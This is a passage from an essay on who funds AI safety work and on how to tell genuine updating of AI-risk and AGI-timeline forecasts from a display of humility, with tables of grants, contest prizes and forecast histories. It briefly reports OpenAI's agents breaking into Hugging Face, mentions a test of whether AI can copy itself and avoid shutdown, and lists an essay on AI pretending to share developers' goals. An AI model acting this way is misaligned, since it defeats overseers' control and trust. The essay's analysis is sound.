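| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
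| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

On these figures, Coefficient gave about 72% of the total in 2025 and will give about 54% in 2026. The shares are rough because some funders give through each other and the table leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety research.

The funders also overlap more than the table shows. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, is paying the rest. Manifund also lists Moskovitz among the donors to Lightcone Commons, a funder that started in July 2026.

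Coefficient Giving is growing quickly because of what its staff believe about AI. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking warns that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world isn't ready. The organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The head of grantmaking is uncertain about timelines, but thinks that people who took short ones seriously "are looking increasingly correct" and that most of the work is worthwhile even if transformative AI takes much longer. One team plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others allow for a range of dates.

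Coefficient has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. That helps applicants who would otherwise wait months, but it also means two people's opinions can settle whether a project goes ahead.

### The sceptic of 2012

Coefficient became interested in AI in large part because Holden Karnofsky changed his mind. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later ran Open Philanthropy. Soon after starting GiveWell, he met people who told him about MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute.

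In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalls finding the subject fascinating but feeling unqualified to judge it. He noticed that few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and concluded that the experts probably had strong counterarguments he hadn't heard. This was roughly the modesty Lewis recommends, except that Karnofsky had to guess the opinions of the experts he was deferring to. In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that the institute wasn't a strong opportunity for donors.

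Karnofsky set out his own objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would fit human values. Karnofsky thought this was extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory before the world depended on it.

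Karnofsky's second objection was that AI could be a tool and not an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to you, but it doesn't drive you there or try to trick you into going. He thought very advanced AI could work the same way, and that the institute was ignoring this safer option. He also thought the institute's predictions depended on a sudden jump to AGI. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

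Karnofsky doubted the institute as well as its arguments. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that showed it. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of a year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and said that better endorsements could also change his mind.

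### Why he changed his mind

By early 2015, Karnofsky thought the danger from AI was real, mainly because he had a new explanation for the experts' silence about it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it, but didn't necessarily have reasons to dismiss it.

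Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was much like the institute's, so he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that it would be hard to give AI the right values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he had made. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

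Karnofsky had also learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. With these methods, agents seemed easier to build than tools, and it seemed harder to see how a system reached its decisions. Meanwhile, MIRI had become better organised. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

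Several of these reasons are events Karnofsky hadn't expected, and anyone could have checked how reviewers received Bostrom's book. But he may have read too much into the lack of good objections. If most AI researchers had never thought about the problem, their failure to produce a strong counterargument was only weak evidence that none existed.

Karnofsky doesn't think stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people kept him from changing his mind sooner. He says he changed it gradually, mostly in response to new observations. He also acknowledges that his new views could be as flawed as the old ones.

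### How much came from his friends?

Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a relatively minor factor in his change of mind. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and introduced him to many people's views. His other housemates were sympathetic to effective altruism but less involved in it. Some of these relationships also dated from before he changed his mind. He thanked Beckstead, Tuna and the AI researcher Dario Amodei for their comments on a draft of the 2012 critique, so knowing them hadn't stopped him from publishing it.

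His friends had much more influence on his timelines. In May 2016, he put at least a 10% chance on there being, within 20 years, "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He explained in Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that expert surveys and extrapolations of past trends were consistent with this figure, but he thought both had serious flaws. He relied heavily on long discussions with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends.

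The advisers and three other early-career researchers listed the main unsolved problems in AI. None of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error, and the group's combined view pointed to a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers weren't a representative sample and that outsiders couldn't check his reasoning properly, because it depended on many conversations that nobody had written up. A reader who adopted his 10% was therefore relying on Karnofsky's assessment of his friends' judgment.

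In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky reported that his team had asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it didn't know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had spoken to 25. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. But some prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk hadn't spent much time on the question. They also had a good reason to be polite, because Karnofsky's team might soon be funding their field. Karnofsky warned that he might be in an "echo chamber", though he didn't think this was a fatal problem.

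Karnofsky's decision to fund the work didn't depend on a high p(doom). His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident with AI wasn't very likely, but the stakes were enormous and few people were working on the problem, so he thought a philanthropist should take the chance. Someone who put the risk at 3% could have made the same choice.

### What he did with the money

Open Philanthropy helped fund a programme of AI safety grants in 2015 and made AI a major priority in 2016. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

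Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two most important organisations of their kind. It based this opinion largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Those two were probably right about OpenAI's importance, and Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI companies and safety organisations. But the two advisers' opinion of their own employer was hardly independent evidence.

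Because he had been wrong, Karnofsky also resolved to count a lack of expert endorsements less heavily against an idea, and to give more weight to arguments that attracted attention among effective altruists. At the same time, Open Philanthropy began funding the growth of the effective altruism community, with Beckstead in charge.

Each decision was reasonable, since the community had noticed a danger that most experts had ignored. But together the decisions make it easier for a funder to mistake its own influence for evidence. Its grants may bring more people into a community that worries about AI. If it then treats the community's worry as a reason to make more grants, it is partly responding to the effects of its own spending.

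Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the current chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to work on global health and was at first sceptical of the focus on AI. He now thinks the early bets on AI look good in hindsight. His promotion is some evidence that doubting the focus on AI didn't ruin a career there, but he no longer seems to have those doubts.

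### Paying people to disagree

Two funders have offered money to anyone who could show they were wrong about AI. The first was the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. Beckstead had left Open Philanthropy to run it. In September 2022 the fund announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its views, and published the credences it wanted people to challenge.

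The FTX Future Fund gave a 20% chance that someone would develop AGI by 2043. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, it put the chance that humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe at 15%. The fund offered $500,000 for an essay that moved this second estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

The thresholds favoured sceptics more than they appear to. A credence of 15% is odds of 3 to 17. To lower it to 3%, an essay would need evidence about six times as likely if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one. To raise it to 75%, the evidence would have to be 17 times as likely if there will be a catastrophe as if there won't. The ratios for the $500,000 prizes were much closer, at about 2.3 for lowering the credence and 3.1 for raising it.

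FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the closing date. The fund's staff resigned and the fund never awarded the prizes, so nobody found out whether it would publicly abandon its own estimate after reading an essay.

Open Philanthropy then ran its own AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, with similar questions and $225,000 in prizes. It dropped the thresholds and rewarded essays for informing the judges' thinking, so an essay could win without changing anyone's credence.

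| Prize | Winners | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish | Interest rates suggest that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to pretend to share its developers' goals by default |
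| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates of AI catastrophe based on comparable past events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each step of an argument affects the estimated risk |

Most of these essays argued for less worry about AI than Open Philanthropy had, so the contest did reward disagreement. The judges said they didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and had sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. But when they announced the winners, they didn't report that any of them had changed a credence. They may have changed their minds without publishing it, or they may have admired the essays without being persuaded.

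Through this contest and the adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics hardly changed their views, Open Philanthropy has funded people who think its concerns are exaggerated, and let them publish the result. But these were a prize and a short project, and a young researcher who wants to spend ten years arguing that AI is fairly safe needs a salary throughout. The contest's whole budget was less than 1% of the OpenAI grant.

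### What can disagreement cost?

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk at universities, published *Democratising Risk*. The paper argued that the field relied too much on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share, and that more people should have a say in how humanity deals with such risks. In an EA Forum post about it, Cremer and Kemp said they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish.

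Cremer and Kemp said that some people tried to prevent publication of their paper, largely for fear of offending funders. They also said senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism might lose their funding. They added that they didn't know whether these fears were justified.

Some people who replied thought the paper was weakly argued, which would give reviewers an honest reason to advise against publishing it. Some reviewers may have had that reason while others were worried about money. That worry could do harm even if every funder was willing to support critics, because researchers who expect punishment will keep quiet and never learn they were wrong, and nobody can count the papers they decided not to write.

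Funders sometimes withdraw support because of what people say in public. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew a grant recommendation for an AI safety researcher in October 2026 over public statements that the fund called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to fund work likely to inflame public debate about AI. That is different from punishing someone for an unusual p(doom), but other applicants will have noticed that funders read what they write.

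A funder can also discourage a line of research without disapproving of anyone. Benson-Tilsen has talked to more than five funders, or people close to them, about making humans more intelligent so that they could deal better with problems like AI. Benson-Tilsen remembers all of them replying that this didn't matter because timelines were short. Any method that starts with embryos would take about 20 years to produce an adult researcher, so the reply makes sense for someone who expects AGI by 2033.

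Benson-Tilsen complains that many people who expect AGI soon are repeating arguments they haven't properly examined. Others in the discussion objected that people normally learn arguments from others, and that most do check whether the arguments seem true. The reply from funders would be most worrying if they had all taken their timelines from the same few forecasters. One mistaken forecast could then lead every funder to reject the same project, and the applicant would see it as five separate refusals.

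Applicants with unpopular ideas now have more funders to approach. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million for human self-enhancement and empowerment, which is close to what Benson-Tilsen had proposed. Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky, Soares and Ngo are also among the 15 evaluators who advise Lightcone Commons, which expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. That is a lot of money for people who often disagree with the field's mainstream, although Coefficient expects to give about 22 times as much this year.

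Researchers may have some bargaining power too. Leaders at the February 2026 summit broadly agreed that the field was shorter on talent than on money. If they're right, funders have a reason to tolerate a good researcher's odd opinions. But Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down many good proposals to concentrate on its priorities, so a good researcher with different priorities may not get a grant.

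### Money from AI companies

The next large donors may be people who became rich by building AI. TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy, though the estimate depends on both companies going public. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion.

TNW points out that if the value of AI companies fell, there would be less money for examining their products. Reliance on this money could also put pressure on researchers' opinions. One writer on the EA Forum expects Anthropic's employees to support similar projects to one another, because they share friends, sources of information and a financial interest in the company. The writer also notes that employees of drug companies often give to organisations that criticise the drug industry, so a donor's job doesn't determine what they will fund.

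Berger has said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". When Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they don't profit from companies their policy grants might affect. Coefficient has also given $36.6 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood could examine OpenAI without relying on it for income. Disagreeing with Coefficient would be more awkward for Redwood's researchers, because Coefficient has since recommended over $70 million more for their work.

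## How can real updating be told from a display of humility?

A researcher who depends on a funder can end every talk with "of course, I could be wrong" without changing their beliefs at all. Most listeners will think the researcher is modest. Testing that impression requires looking for something that should have changed but hasn't.

Performative humility is modest language that doesn't match what the speaker has done with their beliefs or plans. The mismatch may be in the credence. If someone whose credence is 3% hears that able people say 25%, and replies that this gives them serious doubts, you would expect them to move away from 3%. Sometimes the credence changes but the plans don't, as when a charity halves its estimate of a danger and then publishes last year's budget with a new justification. People also sometimes misdescribe what moved them, saying that they deferred to the experts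 when they adopted the opinion of three friends.

Outsiders can't see why someone holds firm or agrees, but they can often check what the person wrote down, when, and what they did next. Holding firm can be reasonable if the person accounted for the objection years ago or has already read the report their critic relies on. Agreement can be a display, as when someone looks open-minded by giving an estimate of 25% at a dinner where everybody else says 25%, then goes back to 6% by the morning.

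### Extra cables on the bridge

Yudkowsky praised another kind of humility more than a decade before he attacked modest epistemology. His 2006 essay *The Proper Use of Humility* describes an engineer who is sure a machine won't fail but builds in fail-safes anyway, and a student who double-checks a maths test. Another student, who wants to go home and play video games, gives a humble-sounding reason for not checking even once, which is that nobody can ever be certain, however often they check.

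For Yudkowsky, being humble means taking specific precautions against your own mistakes. He calls it "boasting of your modesty" to admit that you could be wrong and then do nothing about it. A wise person would take the precautions even in a spacesuit light years from anyone they could impress. If you worry that nothing about a bridge is certain, you can make it stronger by adding a few cables, but not by shrugging.

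He also warns against doubting only the conclusions you dislike, like a creationist who asks biologists to be more humble about evolution. In AI safety, someone unworried might object that nobody can predict the future when they hear a risk estimate of 50% but accept one of 0.38%, and someone worried might do the reverse.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, released *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The update forecasts when AI will be able to replace a leading company's software engineers, using three methods based on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the authors worried that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs to confirm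 what they already believed, so they had tried not to look at the results while choosing. They disclosed that Lifland had nevertheless seen the output of a simplified model before setting some of his inputs.

The precaution makes the agreement between the methods stronger evidence, and the disclosure shows readers where to be careful. A forecaster can also list limitations for show. If none of them led to a wider forecast, the list is closer to a display of humility than to real updating.

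Ordinary politeness shouldn't count against anyone, though. People who play down their abilities may just be pleasant to work with. A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of *The Proper Use of Humility* defended social modesty because it stops everyone on a successful project from claiming the credit.

### How far did the estimate move?

Psychologists who study advice measure how far people move towards somebody else's estimate:

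weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who moves halfway towards it scores 0.5, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The newcomer who started with an independent impression of 6%, heard 25% and ended at 15% scores (15 − 6)/(25 − 6), or 0.47. If they had praised the others' expertise at length and then moved to 7%, they would have scored 0.05.

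In experiments, people typically move an average of 20% to 40% of the way toward an adviser's estimate. That is usually too little when the adviser knows as much as they do, since moving halfway would be more accurate. In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that people often pick one of the two estimates instead of combining them, so a group can average 30% even though few of its members moved by that amount. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, such as dates and distances, so 30% isn't a standard for judging updates to p(doom).

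The score also depends on the scale. With percentages, the medians in the adversarial collaboration give the concerned group a score of 0.20 and the sceptics 0.0008, which makes the concerned group look about 250 times as open to persuasion. With the logarithm of the odds, the scores are 0.05 and 0.03. A sceptic whose estimate is close to zero can double it and still move by only a fraction of a percentage point.

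People can easily game this test by lying about their original estimate. A researcher whose estimate has been 15% for years can claim that a colleague's estimate of 25% just raised it from 6%. The test can also misjudge honest people who have already taken the advice into account. If you adjusted for AI researchers' median of 5% last year, you shouldn't adjust again just because someone quotes it.

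### Writing it down first

People who publish their estimate beforehand can't invent a different starting point later, and they can also publish what would change their minds. Suppose the newcomer's estimate is 6%. They write that they will raise it to 15% if independent testers find by the end of 2027 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and lower it to 5% if the testers don't. These numbers are consistent only if the newcomer gives that finding a 10% chance, because 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%. If they think the finding is 40% likely, their estimate should already be 9%.

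In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of software task, measured in human expert time, that AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. A new model had reached about 12 hours, compared with about five for one released two and a half months earlier. She noted that the measurement was noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because she had published her percentiles, she couldn't later convince herself that she had expected this progress all along.

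Evidence can also show people that progress is slower than they expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled thinking there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks by August. He found that progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

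*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with many numerical predictions, so its authors could later compare the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and they later revised this to about 75%. Kokotajlo speeds up or slows down the rest of the scenario in proportion. In August 2026 this method gave a slightly earlier date than the project's model did, so he moved his forecast one month earlier.

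People can cheat by choosing conditions too vague to check, or by deciding afterwards that an awkward result doesn't count. An honest forecaster may also be tempted to dismiss such a result. The worst miss in *AI 2027* was its prediction about public attention to AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the authors wondered whether they had picked a poor survey, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. A commenter trusted the survey more than the authors' impressions, objecting that these came disproportionately from people who are excited or worried about AI. One of the authors replied that readers who knew nothing else should also trust the survey more.

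This test is also unfair to people who update on evidence they didn't anticipate. Few forecasters would have listed "a Nobel laureate resigns to warn about AI" among the events that might change their minds, but updating on it could still be reasonable.

### Can you see your next update coming?

The word "again" in Cotra's title implies that she had underestimated AI before. If you have done so several times, your next forecast should probably already allow for it. In general, your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose you are at 5% and see an even chance of being at 15% next year. For 5% to be the average, your credence in the other case would have to be −5%, which is impossible. Even if it would fall to 0%, the average is 7.5%, so you should be at least that high now.

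Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, wrote about people who break this rule in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). When a new model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who weren't worried about AI try it and become much more worried. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, or if something else surprised them, such as experts quitting their jobs. But if they had fully expected a model this good, its arrival gives them little reason to change their view, so they should either have been more worried before or be less worried now.

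In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. This is compatible with the rule that your credence now should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later. Under that rule, if your credence is p, the chance that you will ever reach a higher credence q can't be more than p/q. Otherwise your average future credence would be above p even if you dropped to zero in every other case. Someone at 5% can therefore have up to a 50% chance of reaching 10%, and up to a 10% chance of reaching 50%. Carlsmith's increase doesn't show whether he could have predicted it, but he published both numbers and wrote a long essay about the mistake such a change might involve.

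The rule is easy to misapply because it concerns the average change, not the direction. Suppose your p(doom) is 5%, and you think there is a 90% chance that next year will be quiet and lower it to 4.5%, and a 10% chance that something alarming will raise it to 9.5%. The average is exactly 5%, even though you can be fairly sure that your next change will be downwards. Someone who lowers their p(doom) a little every year may therefore be updating correctly.

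Someone who knows that repeated changes in the same direction look suspicious can fake responsiveness by making small changes in alternating directions. And an honest person may change their view in the same direction several times in a row just because the evidence kept surprising them.

### How much movement is too much?

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a second test from the same rule. They measure the uncertainty in a credence p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If someone updates correctly, the expected sum of the squared changes in their credence equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

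The proof for one change takes two lines. Call today's credence p and tomorrow's p′, and write E for the average over everything that might happen. The average of p′ is p, so

expected squared change = E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = (p − p²) − (E[p′] − E[p′²]) = E[p′²] − p².

When someone updates as a Bayesian, the expected squared change in their probability p equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). The same holds for a series of updates if the squared changes are added up. A person can therefore change their mind a lot, but on average the changes should leave them closer to certainty.

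| Credences over time | Sum of squared changes | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 35%, 25%, 10% | 0.055 | 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 |
| 20%, 40%, 20%, 40%, 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 |
| 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.04 | 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 |

The two totals are close in the first series. In the second series, the person has changed their mind four times and is no nearer to an answer, so they may be overreacting to each piece of news. In the third, the person has become much more certain through small steps in one direction, and may have been too slow to accept the early evidence.

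A single series like these is not enough evidence to accuse anyone. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, then learns whether it happened. The squared change is 0.04 if it didn't and 0.64 if it did. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, as the theorem requires, but neither possible value is close to that. Judging a person would require their forecasts on many questions, and hardly anyone has published a long series of estimates of even one AI risk.

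The test also can't detect the most common kind of display. Someone who says "I could be wrong" for ten years but keeps their estimate at 3% passes, because neither their belief nor their uncertainty has changed.

People sometimes become less certain as they learn more. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast of when AI could take over coding. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily rise, especially if timelines turned out to be longer.

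### Eight years of AI 2027 revisions

After the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025, news reports described the *AI 2027* team as backing away from a confident prediction. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* says the team never made one, and gives a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the older statements used other definitions.

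| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

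Several reports compared the 2027 date in the AI 2027 scenario, which was roughly the most likely year for AGI, with a newer median. When a forecast has a long tail of later years, its median is later than its most likely year, so the comparison made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median has been no later than December 2030 since 2021, so throughout that period he has given AGI by the end of 2030 about a 50% chance or more.

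Both people revised their forecasts in both directions and mostly recorded why. In July 2025, for example, Lifland's median moved to a later date after the team corrected its model. But his earlier forecasts had moved towards shorter timelines five times in a row. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16, so this is weak evidence that he was slow to update.

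The rule about expected credences doesn't strictly apply to medians, either. If you think AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that chance puts your median five years away, your median date will get one year later with each year that passes without AGI. Your critics would complain that you kept moving the date, even though you were following the rule.

In 2026 the forecasts became shorter again. By August, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace software engineers was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it likely that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed it down. In August even Kokotajlo had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65%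 chance of AGI, by the definition in the table, before 2028.

Their main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. The authors calculated that AI itself had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the team's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Because they had published that model, anyone can check that the news would have surprised them.

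A surprise like this can justify a big change. Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that AI will replace human researchers in 2027, and you would expect to see such a speed-up 12% of the time if it will and 1% of the time if it won't. Overall, you give the speed-up a 3.75% chance. When you see it, your odds rise twelvefold, from 1:3 to 4:1, which is a credence of 80%. But the answer depends almost entirely on the 12:1 ratio, and people can honestly disagree about that.

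Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the evidence is weaker than this. Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings, but less than three weeks after the report came out explained why that now seemed wrong. The report is about automating AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that is better than experts at everything. Much of the speed-up may also come from extra computing power for experiments. Tadepalli also distrusts staff reports of how much AI helps them. If AI really made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers were asked how much staff or computing power they would give up for the latest AI, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

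Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the report "suspiciously asymmetric". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains, more as Carlsmith does, that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier, since the companies had already been describing their own pace. Mowshowitz also worries that some are going too far, and puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The same person could fit both complaints by ignoring the evidence for months and then overreacting to one report.

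None of this shows that the November forecast is a display. The authors changed their numbers sharply, explained why and began investigating why their model had failed. If no such AI has arrived by the end of 2027, readers can see whether the authors change their forecasts as readily in the other direction.

### When should the plans change?

Someone who really expects AGI within three years should probably make different plans from someone who expects it in thirty. In February 2024, Kokotajlo said he expected to need his money within about three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. This seems unlikely to be for show, since people can later ask him what he did with his savings.

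In 2026, Toby Ord asked how people should plan when they are very unsure about when AI will transform the world. He argues that able people with different expertise disagree about the timing, so anyone with a narrow forecast must think their epistemic peers are very unlikely to be right. Ord calls the alternative "broad timelines". His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

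He then applies this to his own work. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and for a while after publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought there might not be time for another. But he gives only a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He now thinks he overrated the argument against writing one. He also thinks people who work on AI risk may be neglecting other slow projects, such as starting a research field or training students, and that they should spend less time on the daily AI news, because if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world will look very different by then.

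Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of this but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. If you treat that milestone as Ord's deadline, a five-year project would keep only about half its value. Apart from the probabilities, Greenblatt thinks work aimed at an early arrival does more good, because the danger is greater and it is easier to plan for a world like today's. He also expects such work to remain useful if AI comes late.

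Even someone with Ord's 20% could accept this reasoning. If an hour of work did more than four times as much good in worlds where AI arrives within five years as in the others, they should spend it on those worlds, since 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Ord and a colleague who never changes plans could both have thought carefully about uncertainty. Another commenter accepted broad timelines but still thought people were doing too little about short ones, particularly too little to slow AI down.

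A person can change their mind without changing their plans. Karnofsky thought AI safety was worth funding even if p(doom) was not high, and a funder with that view could reasonably make the same grants after moving from 25% to 5%. It helps to ask beforehand what credence would change the decision. If no credence between 1% and 99% would, the person's plans don't depend on their estimates and can't show whether those estimates are sincere.

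Plans may also lag behind beliefs for practical reasons. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when his team began drafting their scenario in January 2024. It had moved to 2028 before publication, but changing the story would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. People can also act differently without having changed their minds. The November update called urgently for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, but the authors had already published proposals for slowing that development, so the call isn't strong evidence that they changed their minds.

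A bet is harder to dismiss as a display of humility if losing the money would hurt. Betting on extinction rarely makes sense, because nobody would be left to collect, but people can bet on AI progress. A rich person can also gain a reputation for sincerity from a bet they would hardly notice losing, and a student who refuses to bet may just need the money for rent.

### Friends and strangers

The remaining check is to compare how people respond to similar disagreement from inside and outside their circle. The newcomer at 6% gave a weight of 0.47 to respected colleagues who said 25%. If the newcomer thought superforecasters were equally good judges, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% should lower the newcomer's estimate from 6% to about 3.3%. If the estimate fell only to 5.8%, the newcomer would be giving the superforecasters a weight of about 0.04.

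There could be a good reason for this, since the superforecasters answered a narrower question and underestimated AI progress. But the newcomer should look just as hard for reasons to discount the 25% estimate, which covered dangers other than AI and came from people who had mostly chosen careers in reducing them. Someone who claims to defer to experts but discounts only strangers' estimates is deferring to friends.

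Someone can pass this test dishonestly by quoting a few outsiders and giving their views no weight, or by choosing outsiders who already agree. The test can also give the wrong result for someone whose friends do know more than outsiders. A virologist should listen more to other virologists about viruses than to a random sample of the public, even if those virologists are friends.

Lifland gives an honest account of this kind of influence on his own forecasts. In 2021 his median forecast was 2060, and he made some allowance for people who expect AI soon being more likely to work on it. In mid-2024 he moved from 2038 to 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. He could have described this as listening to experts, and he may have had better grounds by 2024 for trusting those people, since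 AI had advanced faster than he expected, but he doesn't use that to explain the change.

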